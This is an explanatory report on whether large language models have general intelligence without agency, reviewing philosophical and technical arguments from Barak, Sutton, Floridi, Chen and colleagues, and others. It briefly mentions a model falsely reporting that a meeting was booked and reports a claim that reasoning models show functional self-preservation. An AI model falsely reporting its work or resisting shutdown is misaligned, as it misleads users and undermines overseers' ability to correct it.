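# Whether large language models have general intelligence without agency, and what is hard or easy for AI

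## The claim, its terms and where it came from

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained to predict text. They have become the most familiar form of artificial intelligence since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and they now write essays, translate, solve mathematical problems and produce working computer code. An LLM on its own does not look for food, avoid danger or resume unfinished work the next day. Some researchers and commentators conclude that LLMs show intelligence can exist without agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting. Willison (2025) wrote on his weblog that "LLMs are intelligence without agency".

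The full thesis is that machines acquired general intelligence before agency, which even worms have, because agency is harder to build. It combines two ideas. The first comes from *gpt as an intelligence forklift*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares intelligence with physical strength. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so in practice the strength belongs to the person and the machine together, and the forklift needs no aims of its own. A text predictor can likewise lend its user problem-solving ability. The second idea comes from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods. It attributes agency to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which steers along chemical gradients, to fruit flies that court mates and to mice that forage,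 and says engineers still do not know how to build it.

Evidence can bear on three separate claims here:

- The generality claim: today's LLMs have general intelligence.
- The absence claim: they lack agency.
- The difficulty claim: agency is hard for machines, harder than the abilities LLMs already have.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A commenter on the forklift post agreed that training a network to predict text gives it mostly intelligence and little agency, but added that such a network is very easy to turn into an agent, citing AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop. The commenter thus accepted the generality and absence claims but not the difficulty claim, and took agency to be missing because nobody had yet added it. The argument in the Transmitter essay does not depend on whether LLMs are general. If a system built from an LLM turns out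 to be an agent, the absence claim is false for that system, but the difficulty claim can still be true of how long the work took.

### What an LLM does with a prompt

Training starts from a very large body of text, cut into words and word fragments that engineers call tokens. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. After "The capital of France is", a network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training minimizes the sum

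−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

by nudging the parameters, over and over, in whatever direction lowers it.

That formula contains no term for a goal in the world, but it indirectly includes everything that helps to predict text. This covers a lot, since the text includes chess commentary, legal opinions and chemistry homework. The forklift post gives an extreme example, in which a model is given a year's worth of physics papers and asked to predict the next one. A model that did this well would have to be good at physics.

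Developers then use human ratings of the network's answers to train it further, making the preferred kind more likely. They also give it tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and reinforce the outputs that succeed.

The parameters ordinarily stay fixed when someone uses the finished model. The network takes in the prompt and produces probabilities for the next token, and a sampling routine picks one and adds it to the text. The process repeats on the longer text and stops when the token picked is one that marks the end. The network itself stores no record of the exchange. A chatbot can refer back to earlier messages because the surrounding software feeds the conversation in again each time.

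### One meeting, with and without a harness

Suppose a user asks a model to find an hour next week when the user, Ana and Ben are all free, and to book it. A bare model can only return text, so it cannot change the calendars or find out whether Ben is on holiday. A good answer would ask for the three calendars or draft a message to Ana and Ben, while a bad one would say the meeting was booked when it wasn't.

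The same model, with the same parameters, can also run inside a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. This report calls the combination a language-model agent, meaning an LLM in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and continues.

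The harness adds a description of three tools to the user's request. The tools read calendars, create events and send email. The model first outputs a line in an agreed format that names the calendar tool and the three people. The harness recognizes the format, runs the query, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. All three people are free on Tuesday at ten, so the model outputs a request to create an event in the usual room. The calendar software returns an error because another group has the room. The harness appends the error to the text, and the model outputs a new request with a different room, which succeeds. Two hours later Ben declines, and his message restarts the loop. With the whole history in its prompt, the model produces a request for Wednesday afternoon and a note to Ana about the change.

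The network is identical in both cases. The harness applied the network's outputs to the calendar, fed each result into the next step and kept the history. It also detected Ben's reply and started the model again. The user supplied the goal throughout. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which files hold an agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language, and the agent revises its plans during the day in response to events.

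So "LLMs lack agency" can be true of the bare network but false of the network in its harness, and much disagreement comes from that difference alone. Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, writes that LLMs have answered questions and solved well-described problems but have not made decisions that affect the real world, which describes the bare network well. In the same year, van Duijn and colleagues write of LLMs that run code, browse the web and interact with other agents, by which they mean the network together with its harness.

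But the equation makes the boundary look cleaner than it is. When developers reinforce outputs that complete tasks with tools, the tendency to read an error and try another room ends up partly in the network's parameters. A harness that looped a network without that tendency would achieve little. In the comments under the forklift post, its author estimated that 99.9 percent of the computation in a GPT-4 trading agent came from the text predictor, with human feedback, fine-tuning and prompts as thin layers on top. That was a rough figure for models of that time, and the forklift comparison fits less well as developers devote more of the training to tasks.

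### General intelligence

Neither intelligence nor general intelligence has an agreed definition. The most useful definition for testing the generality claim is competence across many kinds of cognitive task, with real depth in each. It follows Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who answer yes in their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes their breadth as covering mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and their depth as strong performance within those domains rather than superficial engagement. Chen, Belkin and colleagues don't require perfection or mastery of every task because, they argue, no individual person has either. They also don't require a general intelligence to work the way a human brain does or to surpass human beings.

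Older definitions of general intelligence included physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The later "coffee test" requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. An LLM without a robot body fails both standards, however well it does in mathematics. Anyone who prefers these definitions will reject the claim that LLMs have general intelligence, and no written exam should change their mind. The breadth-and-depth definition excludes physical skills by stipulation, and it also excludes agency. Whether it should exclude agency is disputed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* lists "LLMs lack agency" among the objections to which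 Chen and colleagues reply.

Defining general intelligence by breadth and depth also leaves open how uneven a general intelligence can be. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that a person's skill at one kind of problem often predicts their skill at similar ones, whereas current AI systems do excellently on some problems and fail on closely related ones. A system could have a high average in every domain and still fail its user in ways no competent person would. People who accept the same definition and the same scores can therefore still disagree about how much unevenness to allow.

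### Senses of agency

The word "agency" has an even wider range of meanings. Jim R (2023), writing on the Humanist mailing list in March, considered the idea that anything whose actions have effects is an agent, and found it a bit reductive. The post was prompted by an article titled "AI as Agency Without Intelligence", which reverses the claim discussed here. The two claims need not conflict, because software has plenty of agency in the sense of having effects on the world but may have none in the sense of having purposes of its own.

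It helps to arrange the senses as a ladder, with the least demanding at the bottom.

Acting, in the most minimal sense, means responding to an input by affecting the surroundings. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) say that motion-sensitive light switches and single nerve cells act in this sense, and remark that nobody credits them with much agency.

To pursue an assigned goal through obstacles, a system must also detect that an attempt has failed and try something different, as the meeting agent does when the room is unavailable. Researchers use the term "goal-directedness" for the degree to which a system uses its abilities towards a given goal, whoever set the goal.

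Keeping a goal over time means holding on to it through delays and distractions. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring this separately from intelligence, as one of three dimensions of agency: goal persistence, independent operation (proceeding without constant human oversight) and preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences from task to task). They have not yet validated the proposal by experiment, but their criticism of existing tests is still persuasive. Most agent benchmarks count completed tasks. When a model fails to make a booking, that count doesn't show whether it misread a calendar or abandoned the task halfway, which would be a failure of agency.

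A system has endogenous goals if it has goals of its own, beyond those supplied by its prompt, user or harness. A goal can be the system's own and still have a cause. Evolution gave the fruit fly its interest in mates, and training might give a network something comparable. A workable criterion is that the goal persists when the instructions change. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a similar criterion, a persistent internal objective that could survive changes in prompting and evaluation conditions. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) uses a stricter one, which requires internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. Chai and Railton think the goals of present AI agents come mostly from outside. For example, a driverless car's passenger chooses the destination, and the car chooses only the sub-goals and the plan.

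The top level is self-maintenance, which organisms carry out when they feed, repair their tissues and stay alive. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reserves the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, and so far only living things do this. It uses "agentic" for systems inspired by agency, including LLM-based agents.

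| Sense of agency | Thermostat | Fruit fly | Chatbot, one prompt | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at all | Yes | Yes | Only by producing text | Yes, through tools |
| Pursues an assigned goal through obstacles | Barely: it has one response to every disturbance | Gets past obstacles, but nobody assigns the goal | Within one answer, without seeing results | Yes, with varying success |
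| Keeps a goal over time | Yes, until someone turns the dial | Yes, for innate goals | No: nothing runs after the answer | For a limited time, with stored notes |
| Has endogenous goals | No | Yes, from evolution | Disputed | Disputed |
| Maintains itself | No | Yes | No | No |

The ladder is not strictly cumulative. A thermostat can hold its one goal for decades but has almost no way around an obstacle. One commenter on the forklift post called it an agent anyway, using a definition that covers anything that behaves like an error-correcting code, even two thermostats working against each other in a room. Organisms seem to start at the top of the ladder. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* cites bacteria and the Venus flytrap as having agency, with persistent internal state and biological objectives, without this implying any intelligence.

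Chai and Railton would rather drop the single scale and treat agents as points in a space with seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, all without planning. A robotic vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up. Both score low on most dimensions, but Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either an agent. Their scheme is better for comparing systems, while the ladder has the more modest use of identifying which sense of agency a given claim needs. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, object to both because they contest the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. The meeting example gives them some support, because the user,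 the calendar software and Ben's refusal all affected what got booked.

How accurate it is to say that large language models lack agency depends on the system and on the sense of "agency". For a bare network, the claim is nearly right in every sense. For a language-model agent, it is plainly wrong if agency means acting at all and plainly right if it means self-maintenance, while the senses in between require measurement. The Transmitter essay shifts between these senses. Its opening example is a mouse that raids a pantry day after day, which has goals of its own and keeps itself alive. Its example of machine failure is an LLM-based agent that nobody could trust to submit a grant proposal through the U.S. National Institutes of Health website. That agent has an assigned goal and carries it out unreliably. Even if it submitted the proposal without a mistake, it would still have nothing like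 the mouse's appetite, which the mouse has despite being unable to submit a proposal.

### Four meanings of "hard"

The difficulty claim depends on a word that has at least four meanings in this debate.

A task can be hard for people, meaning that it takes effort, training or rare talent, as chess does but recognizing a face does not. A task can also be computationally demanding, meaning that the number of steps grows steeply with the size of the problem. For example, a program that tries every order of 10 errands has to check about 3.6 million orders. At a billion orders per second, this takes a fraction of a second. With 20 errands, the program needs about 77 years, unless the programmer finds a method that avoids checking every order.

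A skill can also be hard to learn from the available data, for example because few examples exist, feedback comes late, or verifiability is low, meaning that a machine cannot easily and reliably check whether an answer or action was right. "Hard" can also mean only that AI systems acquire the skill late.

Booking a meeting shows the difference between all four. People find it dull and easy. The computation is trivial, since three calendars for one week contain few free hours. Learning the task from text is harder, because the internet holds far more writing about meetings than records of the clicks, errors and second attempts that went into arranging one. Software that could book a meeting from a plain request arrived decades after software that played good chess.

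Arguments for the difficulty claim usually infer that a skill is inherently hard for AI because AI acquired it late. That inference needs support. A skill may arrive late because it requires vast computation, because the data did not exist, or because few people worked on it. These explanations have different implications for future progress. A company can pay to collect missing data, but computation that grows exponentially would exceed any budget.

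### From chess to chatbots

AI research began with tasks that are hard for people. Early programs played checkers and chess, proved theorems in logic and solved algebra problems, and their success made researchers confident about other tasks. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects their forecasts, including Herbert Simon's in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon also held that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognize one's mother, which would leave out perception. By the mid-1970s, two government reviews, one British and one American, had judged the field's prospects very poor, and funding fell sharply.

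The Transmitter essay predicts that combining modules for perception, planning and action will not produce robust purposeful behavior, and it bases this forecast on the history of computer vision. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to oriented edges and others that combine such signals over space. According to the essay, engineers wrote separate programs for edges, shading and motion and meant to assemble them into a seeing machine, but the programs failed when the lighting changed or when one object partly hid another. Computer vision did eventually succeed, as the essay acknowledges, once networks learned from data. The precedent is therefore better evidence that agency will come slowly and by an unplanned route than that present methods cannot produce it.

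The expert systems of the 1980s encoded the rules of human specialists. They proved brittle because the specialists also relied on common sense that they had never put into rules. Minsky summed up this experience as "easy things are hard". The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the observation its standard form in 1988, when he wrote that it is comparatively easy to bring machines to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by the very long time over which perception and movement have evolved. Under the paradox, two of the four meanings of "hard", difficulty for people and lateness for machines, are inversely related.

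Rodney Brooks complained that AI researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated scientists found challenging, so he set out to build robots that could sense and act without a reasoning layer. He thought simple agency should come first. LLMs were later developed in the opposite order, with reasoning in text before action.

Mitchell used the observation to warn against judging how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people. She calls this mistake "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", and it is the second of four fallacies she finds in thinking about AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had proposed in 2016 that machines could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of the most challenging domains, and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is far harder for a machine.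 Mitchell lists the hardest things for machines as making sense of what one sees, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone.

In October 2022, *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, by Zador, Richards and colleagues, called for new investment in research that joins neuroscience and AI, with the perception and movement of animals as the standard to reach. ChatGPT appeared the following month, and conversation soon no longer belonged on Mitchell's list. Johnson reports that in a Turing test at UC San Diego, published in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), whose title plays on Brooks's paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess", concedes that by many measures LLMs have passed Turing's test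 and asks whether that makes them intelligent.

For decades, conversation and walking were both easy for people and hard for machines. One difference between them is how much data machines have to learn from. People have written down an enormous amount of what they say to each other, but almost nothing about how they place their feet on a busy sidewalk.

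## Arguments about whether general intelligence requires agency

LLMs learned to converse from text that also includes proofs, diagnoses and legal opinions. A system that can produce all of these may still do nothing until somebody prompts it, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that matters. Some think it has no bearing on intelligence, while others think nothing can be intelligent without goals. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that LLMs have agency but not intelligence.

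### Intelligence without initiative

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose *Nature* comment of February 2026 supplied the breadth-and-depth definition, think the idleness is irrelevant. Johnson's account of their argument yields four premises:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and human beings set the standard for what is sufficient.
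2. We rightly judge whether a person has it from what the person can do.
3. Frontier LLMs perform well enough, in enough domains, to meet the same standard.
4. Acting autonomously is not one of the abilities in question.

They conclude that current LLMs have general intelligence, whether or not they have agency.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the third premise into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that frontier models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for general intelligence because few humans reach it.

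People infer intelligence from behavior rather than observing it directly. A teacher who sees a student solve new physics problems, explain a poem and plan a field trip concludes that the student is intelligent, because that best explains all of it. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and the argument that LLMs are intelligent has the same form. Harder tasks rule out rival explanations. A system with only a store of stock phrases might get through a short chat, but it couldn't solve an olympiad problem written that year. One well-known rival explanation is that an LLM is a "stochastic parrot", a system that recombines patterns from its training data without understanding. Johnson notes that critics who hold this view expect LLMs to fail on truly new problems, so the view can be tested.

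The fourth premise gets less support than it needs. Chen and colleagues defend it with examples of things an intelligent being can do without. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and humans aren't considered less intelligent for lacking that ability. Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. But Hawking chose his own research problems, so he had lost movement but not agency. A parallel case for agency would be a person whom everyone recognizes as intelligent but who has no purposes, and it is hard to think of one.

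Practical reasoning, which is on their own list of domains, is a further problem. If it only means working out what someone should do, an LLM can show it in a single answer. If it includes noticing after several days that a plan is failing, and changing it, it involves a good deal of agency, so a system without agency would lack depth in one of the required domains.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) rejects the second premise as applied to machines. Engineers build LLMs to produce text that resembles the product of thought, so he considers it circular to treat the resemblance as evidence of thought. He thinks that when a system passes the bar exam, we should claim only that it behaves as if it knew the law.

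The strength of this objection depends on the evidence. Evidence E favors real ability over mimicry by the ratio P(E | ability) / P(E | mimicry). When E is fluent, sympathetic conversation, engineers have made it likely on both hypotheses, so the ratio is close to 1 and Salvaggio is right. The ratio is large when E is a program that passes tests its author never saw, because mimicry without ability would be very unlikely to produce one. Salvaggio comes close to granting this when he remarks that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. The objection therefore weakens the lowest tier much more than the expert tier. His own tentative description of intelligence also includes an "impulse" to produce and resolve doubt. A system has an impulse before anyone prompts it, so part of his disagreement with Chen and colleagues is in effect about agency.

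Boaz Barak's *gpt as an intelligence forklift* also separates intelligence from agency, but on computational grounds. It argues that any question that can be put in digital form is a text-prediction problem of some kind, so better predictors can give their users more and more intelligence without being agents.

The problem is that a forklift lifts nothing without a driver. If intelligence, like strength in Barak's comparison, belongs to the driver and machine together, then the predictor alone doesn't have it, and the system that does includes an agent, the user. Barak's argument shows that the agent's share of the computation can be tiny, but Chen and colleagues need the stronger claim that the model is intelligent without the user.

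In the comments, Barak called intelligence and agency independent, and a reader asked which kind of independence he meant. Logical independence only requires examples of each without the other. The Deep Dish offers a pocket calculator, which instantly solves problems few people could do in their heads, and an amoeba, which acts in the world but has almost no intelligence. Statistical independence would mean that knowing a thing's intelligence wouldn't help you predict its agency, which the reader thought was false. Another commenter replied that ants are so numerous that they would make the correlation negative, and the reader answered that counting rocks would make it positive again. The correlation depends on which things one counts, and a forecast about AI should count the systems that companies can build and would want to build.

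### Goals as the essence of intelligence

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from trial, error and reward. He uses the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton adds that a goal must concern the world outside the system, and argues that LLMs have no such goal and so aren't intelligent. When Patel suggested in *Richard Sutton* that an LLM does have a goal, predicting the next token, Sutton answered that tokens simply arrive and predicting them doesn't influence them.

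Sutton's second complaint is about knowledge. Someone who predicts what will happen can check the prediction against what does happen. An LLM in conversation predicts what a person would say, but its parameters don't change if the user's reply is unexpected. Sutton describes this as an inability to be surprised. Patel countered that a model working on a mathematical problem will often abandon one approach and start another, which looks like a response to surprise. Sutton didn't accept this as learning, because nothing changes permanently.

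Patel's best reply concerned the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their developers had trained them to get problems right, and he asked why that shouldn't count as the models' goal. Sutton granted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, and that people in some way give it that goal. But he distinguished mathematics, where the consequences of a step can be computed, from the physical world, where a learner has to discover them. Even with that distinction, the concession restricts his premise to the stage of training in which a network only predicts text. Developers also reward models for writing code that passes tests, which is at least as definite a goal as finding a proof.

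Sutton conceded more in a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarizes in *Rich Sutton*. In it, Sutton asks whether a thermostat has a goal. He borrows his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we should say a system has a goal when that is a useful way to understand its behavior. The meeting agent easily satisfies this criterion. If we know that it is trying to find an hour for three people, we can predict that it will try another room after the first request fails. Knowing only its billions of parameters would not let us predict this. By Sutton's criterion, a language-model agent therefore has a goal, and by McCarthy's definition it has some intelligence.

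In 2026 Sutton sounds less absolute. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's conversation about the company the two men founded, attributes to him the view that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint there is that an LLM's parameters never change while it is in use. Javed grants that new text in the prompt changes the model's output, but says this only draws on what the model learned before. Naively updating the whole network after one new example damages what it already knew, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

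They propose two changes. Each parameter gets its own step size, which the network also learns, so that most parameters barely change with each new example. The training program also keeps adding units with random initial values, and further training shows whether they are useful. Sutton says that without new units, a network uses up the variety it started with. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these methods. Patel sees no reason why a system that learns from experience can't start from an LLM. Unlike the disagreement over the word "intelligent", this one is about what engineers will be able to build.

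Enactive theories of mind require more than Sutton does, because they tie cognition to staying alive. A bacterium must keep rebuilding the membrane and proteins that compose it, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. Enactivists hold that cognition is fundamentally how an organism regulates its interactions with the world by such standards. On this view, an LLM has no basis for developing understanding, because it loses nothing when it gives a wrong answer. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) adds that the capacities of natural minds came from the evolution of agency, not from playing chess.

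That claim is about how minds originate, and it doesn't settle what a mind requires once it exists. Functionalists, who define a mental state by the causal role it plays, see no reason why only living things should have mental states. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that critics confuse the goal of training with the mechanism that training produces. If the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world's causal structure, then the network has such a model, and on her functionalist view it understands the concepts in it. Her evidence includes the discovery by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) of "J-space", an internal workspace through which advanced models route complex, multi-step problems before they produce a token. She thinks this decisively establishes a process analogous to human deliberation, but "decisively" is too strong, because an enactivist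 can accept the finding and still say that nothing is at stake for the network. The finding is harder to reconcile with Salvaggio's description of the whole process as a shuffling of words.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi argues the reverse, that LLMs have agency without intelligence. Van Lier sets out this position in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* before rejecting it. Floridi uses "agent" in the broadest sense, for anything that produces an effect on its environment, so LLMs plainly qualify. He also holds that they act without understanding or reflecting on anything. He concludes that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent.

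Floridi and J. W. Sanders wrote that on this definition there is no difference between a man called Jan and an earthquake. Van Lier thinks this makes the word "agent" useless, since "cause" would do as well. She wants to keep it for something whose actions are up to it. Her test case is a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them on robotic equipment. It works independently, but people fixed its methods and the range of its experiments in advance, so one could also call it advanced automation. Van Lier reasonably leaves open whether the laboratory is an agent. An advantage of her narrower definition is that the answer depends on how the laboratory works, whereas on Floridi's it qualifies regardless.

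Van Lier's objection to the other premise is less convincing. Users write the prompts, judge the replies and correct them, so she treats the user and the LLM together as a single collaborative agent, which is certainly intelligent. But all of that intelligence could come from the user, and van Lier allows that the system can generate text without understanding. Her argument also applies only while somebody supervises, and an agent that works overnight on one instruction gets very little help from its user.

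A simpler reply to Floridi is that there is good evidence that LLMs have cognition and much less that they have agency. LLMs can explain jokes, translate in context and pick up a new task from a single example, as Barandiaran and Almendros note. It is strange to deny such a system any intelligence but grant it agency on a test that an earthquake would also pass.

### Talking automata

Barandiaran and Almendros want to avoid both inflating LLMs and dismissing them. They call an LLM an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It can take a real part in a conversation with a purpose, such as working out how to appeal a parking fine, although the purpose comes from the user. They deny that it is an autonomous agent, on the basis of three conditions from embodied theories of mind:

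- Individuality: an agent produces and maintains itself by its own activity. An LLM's outputs don't produce the LLM and don't even directly affect it.
- Normativity: an agent generates its own norms or goals. An LLM does not.
- Interactional asymmetry: an agent is the origin and sustained source of its dealings with the environment. An LLM fails this one only in part.

They describe five additions that engineers use to turn LLMs into agents: longer memory, planning, checks on their own output, tools, and interaction with other LLMs. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and recovers some agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. The comparison fits memory, but the hero has a purpose of his own to write down. A harness can store notes for an LLM, and the tools and loop let it keep an interaction going, which helps with the third condition.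 None of the five additions makes the system produce itself. Experiments can investigate whether training can give a model goals of its own, as the second condition requires.

One objection is that these conditions depend on a theory that people can reject. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that LLMs comfortably count as agents for those who take the mind to be the processing of representations. Neither side disputes how the network works. Failing the conditions also doesn't limit what a system can do, since a factory-built rescue robot would fail the first but could still pull people out of rubble. Barandiaran and Almendros say it is an empirical question whether LLMs can at least operate as if they were genuine agents.

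Their view does describe the effect on the user well. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a difficult letter may read the draft and change her mind about what she wants to say, whereas a hammer doesn't change its user's intentions in this way. Barandiaran and Almendros coin the word "midtended" for this kind of agency, in which the machine contributes while the user is still forming an intention.

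Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, takes a harder line, from the way an LLM selects its next token. The network gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, controls how sharply the probabilities favor the highest score. Suppose the model must complete "I will ___ the invitation", with a score of 2 for "accept" and 1 for "decline". It outputs "accept" 73 percent of the time at T = 1 and 88 percent of the time at T = 0.5. When it outputs "decline", the model may seem to have weighed the matter and chosen differently. Keshet replies that randomness makes the output indeterminate but doesn't make the model its author, since nothing in the machine has endorsed either answer or would stand by it.

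This seems right about randomness, but it doesn't establish the full claim in the title. Software can also pick the highest-scoring token every time, and then the output doesn't vary. Keshet agrees that freedom doesn't depend on unpredictability, so the conclusion depends on the other premises: moral responsibility requires commitments, commitments require states that have meaning for the system itself, and an LLM's states have meaning only for us, as a thermometer's reading does.

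That last premise rests partly on an outdated description of training. Keshet writes that developers use sampling only after training, and that the network learns by predicting text without generating any of its own. This is true of the first stage of training, but in reinforcement learning, which Barandiaran and Almendros describe, the model samples whole chains of reasoning and the training program rewards the better ones. An LLM trained this way has learned from the results of its own output, so a thermometer is no longer a close comparison, although this kind of learning isn't commitment.

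Keshet's conclusion is also limited to moral responsibility. Dogs and toddlers pursue goals, but we don't hold them morally responsible, so one can accept the argument and still think that a language-model agent pursues the goals people give it. Sekatskaya disagrees with the conclusion more directly. She calls current reasoning models "emergent agents" because, she argues, they respond to at least some reasons and show a functional form of self-preservation. She reserves the term "genuine agent" for future models with continuity over time and a stable personality. Her claim about self-preservation depends on experiments about models' goals.

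### Why the separation may not last

A commenter on the forklift post agrees that intelligence without agency is possible, but adds "temporarily". This fifth position accepts Barak's separation of intelligence from agency but holds that it won't last. Its first premise is that text prediction is the most efficient way to give a machine broad ability. Barak gives the reason in the comments: nobody can take trillions of training steps if the model must act and wait for a reward at each one. The second premise is that a capable predictor needs only modest additions to become an agent, and the third is that agents are more valuable to their users. On this view, developers will therefore keep turning predictors into agents, and intelligence without agency will be only a stage in AI development.

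Barak doesn't dispute that people will build agents or profit from them. He replies that separate, specialized components will handle prediction and agency, with a huge static predictor supplying most of the intelligence in many different agents. If every agent relies on a predictor that others can use too, he argues, a world of many agents with competing aims is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though it might not be any safer. This forecast assumes that rivals have access to comparable predictors and that the agentic part stays small in importance as well as in computation. A component that uses little computation could still control what the whole system does.

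The essayist Gwern, whose essay on why tool AIs want to become agent AIs comes up repeatedly in that discussion, goes further and says that LLMs already contain an enormous amount of agency. Agents wrote the text they learned from. In behavioral cloning, a standard way to train robots and game players, a program learns to imitate recorded choices by minimizing

−Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the learner gives to the action a_t that the demonstrator took in situation s_t. LLM training minimizes the same expression, with the preceding text as the situation and the next token as the action. A network that learns to continue a repair log or a general's letters has to learn something about how people pursue aims. On Gwern's view this explains why people could connect a language model to a command line within weeks of gaining access to one in 2020, and get behavior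 that resembled an agent's.

The shared formula supports Gwern's argument, but it also means that LLMs inherit the weaknesses of imitation. Text records what people did much more often than what would have happened had they done something else. Keshet points out that in the first stage of training, the network always continues the true text and never its own, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A simpler objection is that an LLM answers and then stops. It can write a plan for escaping from a box without caring whether it is in one. Gwern makes a strong case that LLMs have the skills of agents, but this doesn't show that they care about outcomes.

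Sarah Constantin argued in April 2023 that agency needs more than a predictor can provide. She held that an agent needs a model of the world that supports causal reasoning, and goals that survive a change in its concepts. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle still won't prevent one, and a learner that only observes can easily miss this difference between prediction and causation. Goals must also carry over to new concepts, as when a prospector who wants gold learns that it is the element with 79 protons and throws away her pyrite. Constantin saw no method for building a machine that would reliably carry its goals over in this way, and so no method for building one that pursues goals coherently and persistently.

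An LLM has read about barometers and about many experiments in which someone intervened. It can also learn by intervening itself in a video game or a programming environment. This weakens the causal part of her argument. The part about changing concepts is harder to dismiss, because a goal in a prompt consists of words, and someone or something has to apply them to situations the writer never considered.

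In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin later withdrew the 2023 post as written, saying she had underrated the industry. She now expects it to eventually build minds as fully intelligent as ours. But she still thinks there is something special about agency, which humans and other mammals have and which may include awareness of one's own existence, and she didn't think the models of that time had it. Her change of mind is mostly about money and incentives. Investors will pay for hard things that she had assumed nobody would fund, which makes the problem look more likely to be solved even though it is as hard as before.

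A reader of that essay describes holding conversations while half asleep, answering simple questions but unable to do any sums, and remembering nothing afterwards. The reader suspects that LLMs have reproduced roughly this part of the mind. This is only an anecdote, and LLMs can do sums, but it is the closest this literature comes to a human example of language without the speaker's usual agency.

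### Animals acted first

Animals pursued food and mates long before any of them could reason in words, whereas LLMs could write proofs before people trusted them to book a flight. Sutton thinks the order in which abilities evolved shows which ones are basic. He told Patel that we were animals before we had language, that language is a thin veneer, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied that no squirrel has gone to the moon, and that the important thing to explain is what allows people to do so. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, which requires a long sequence of steps that nobody could work out alone and that each generation learns by imitating the last. Sutton accepted the account but still considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

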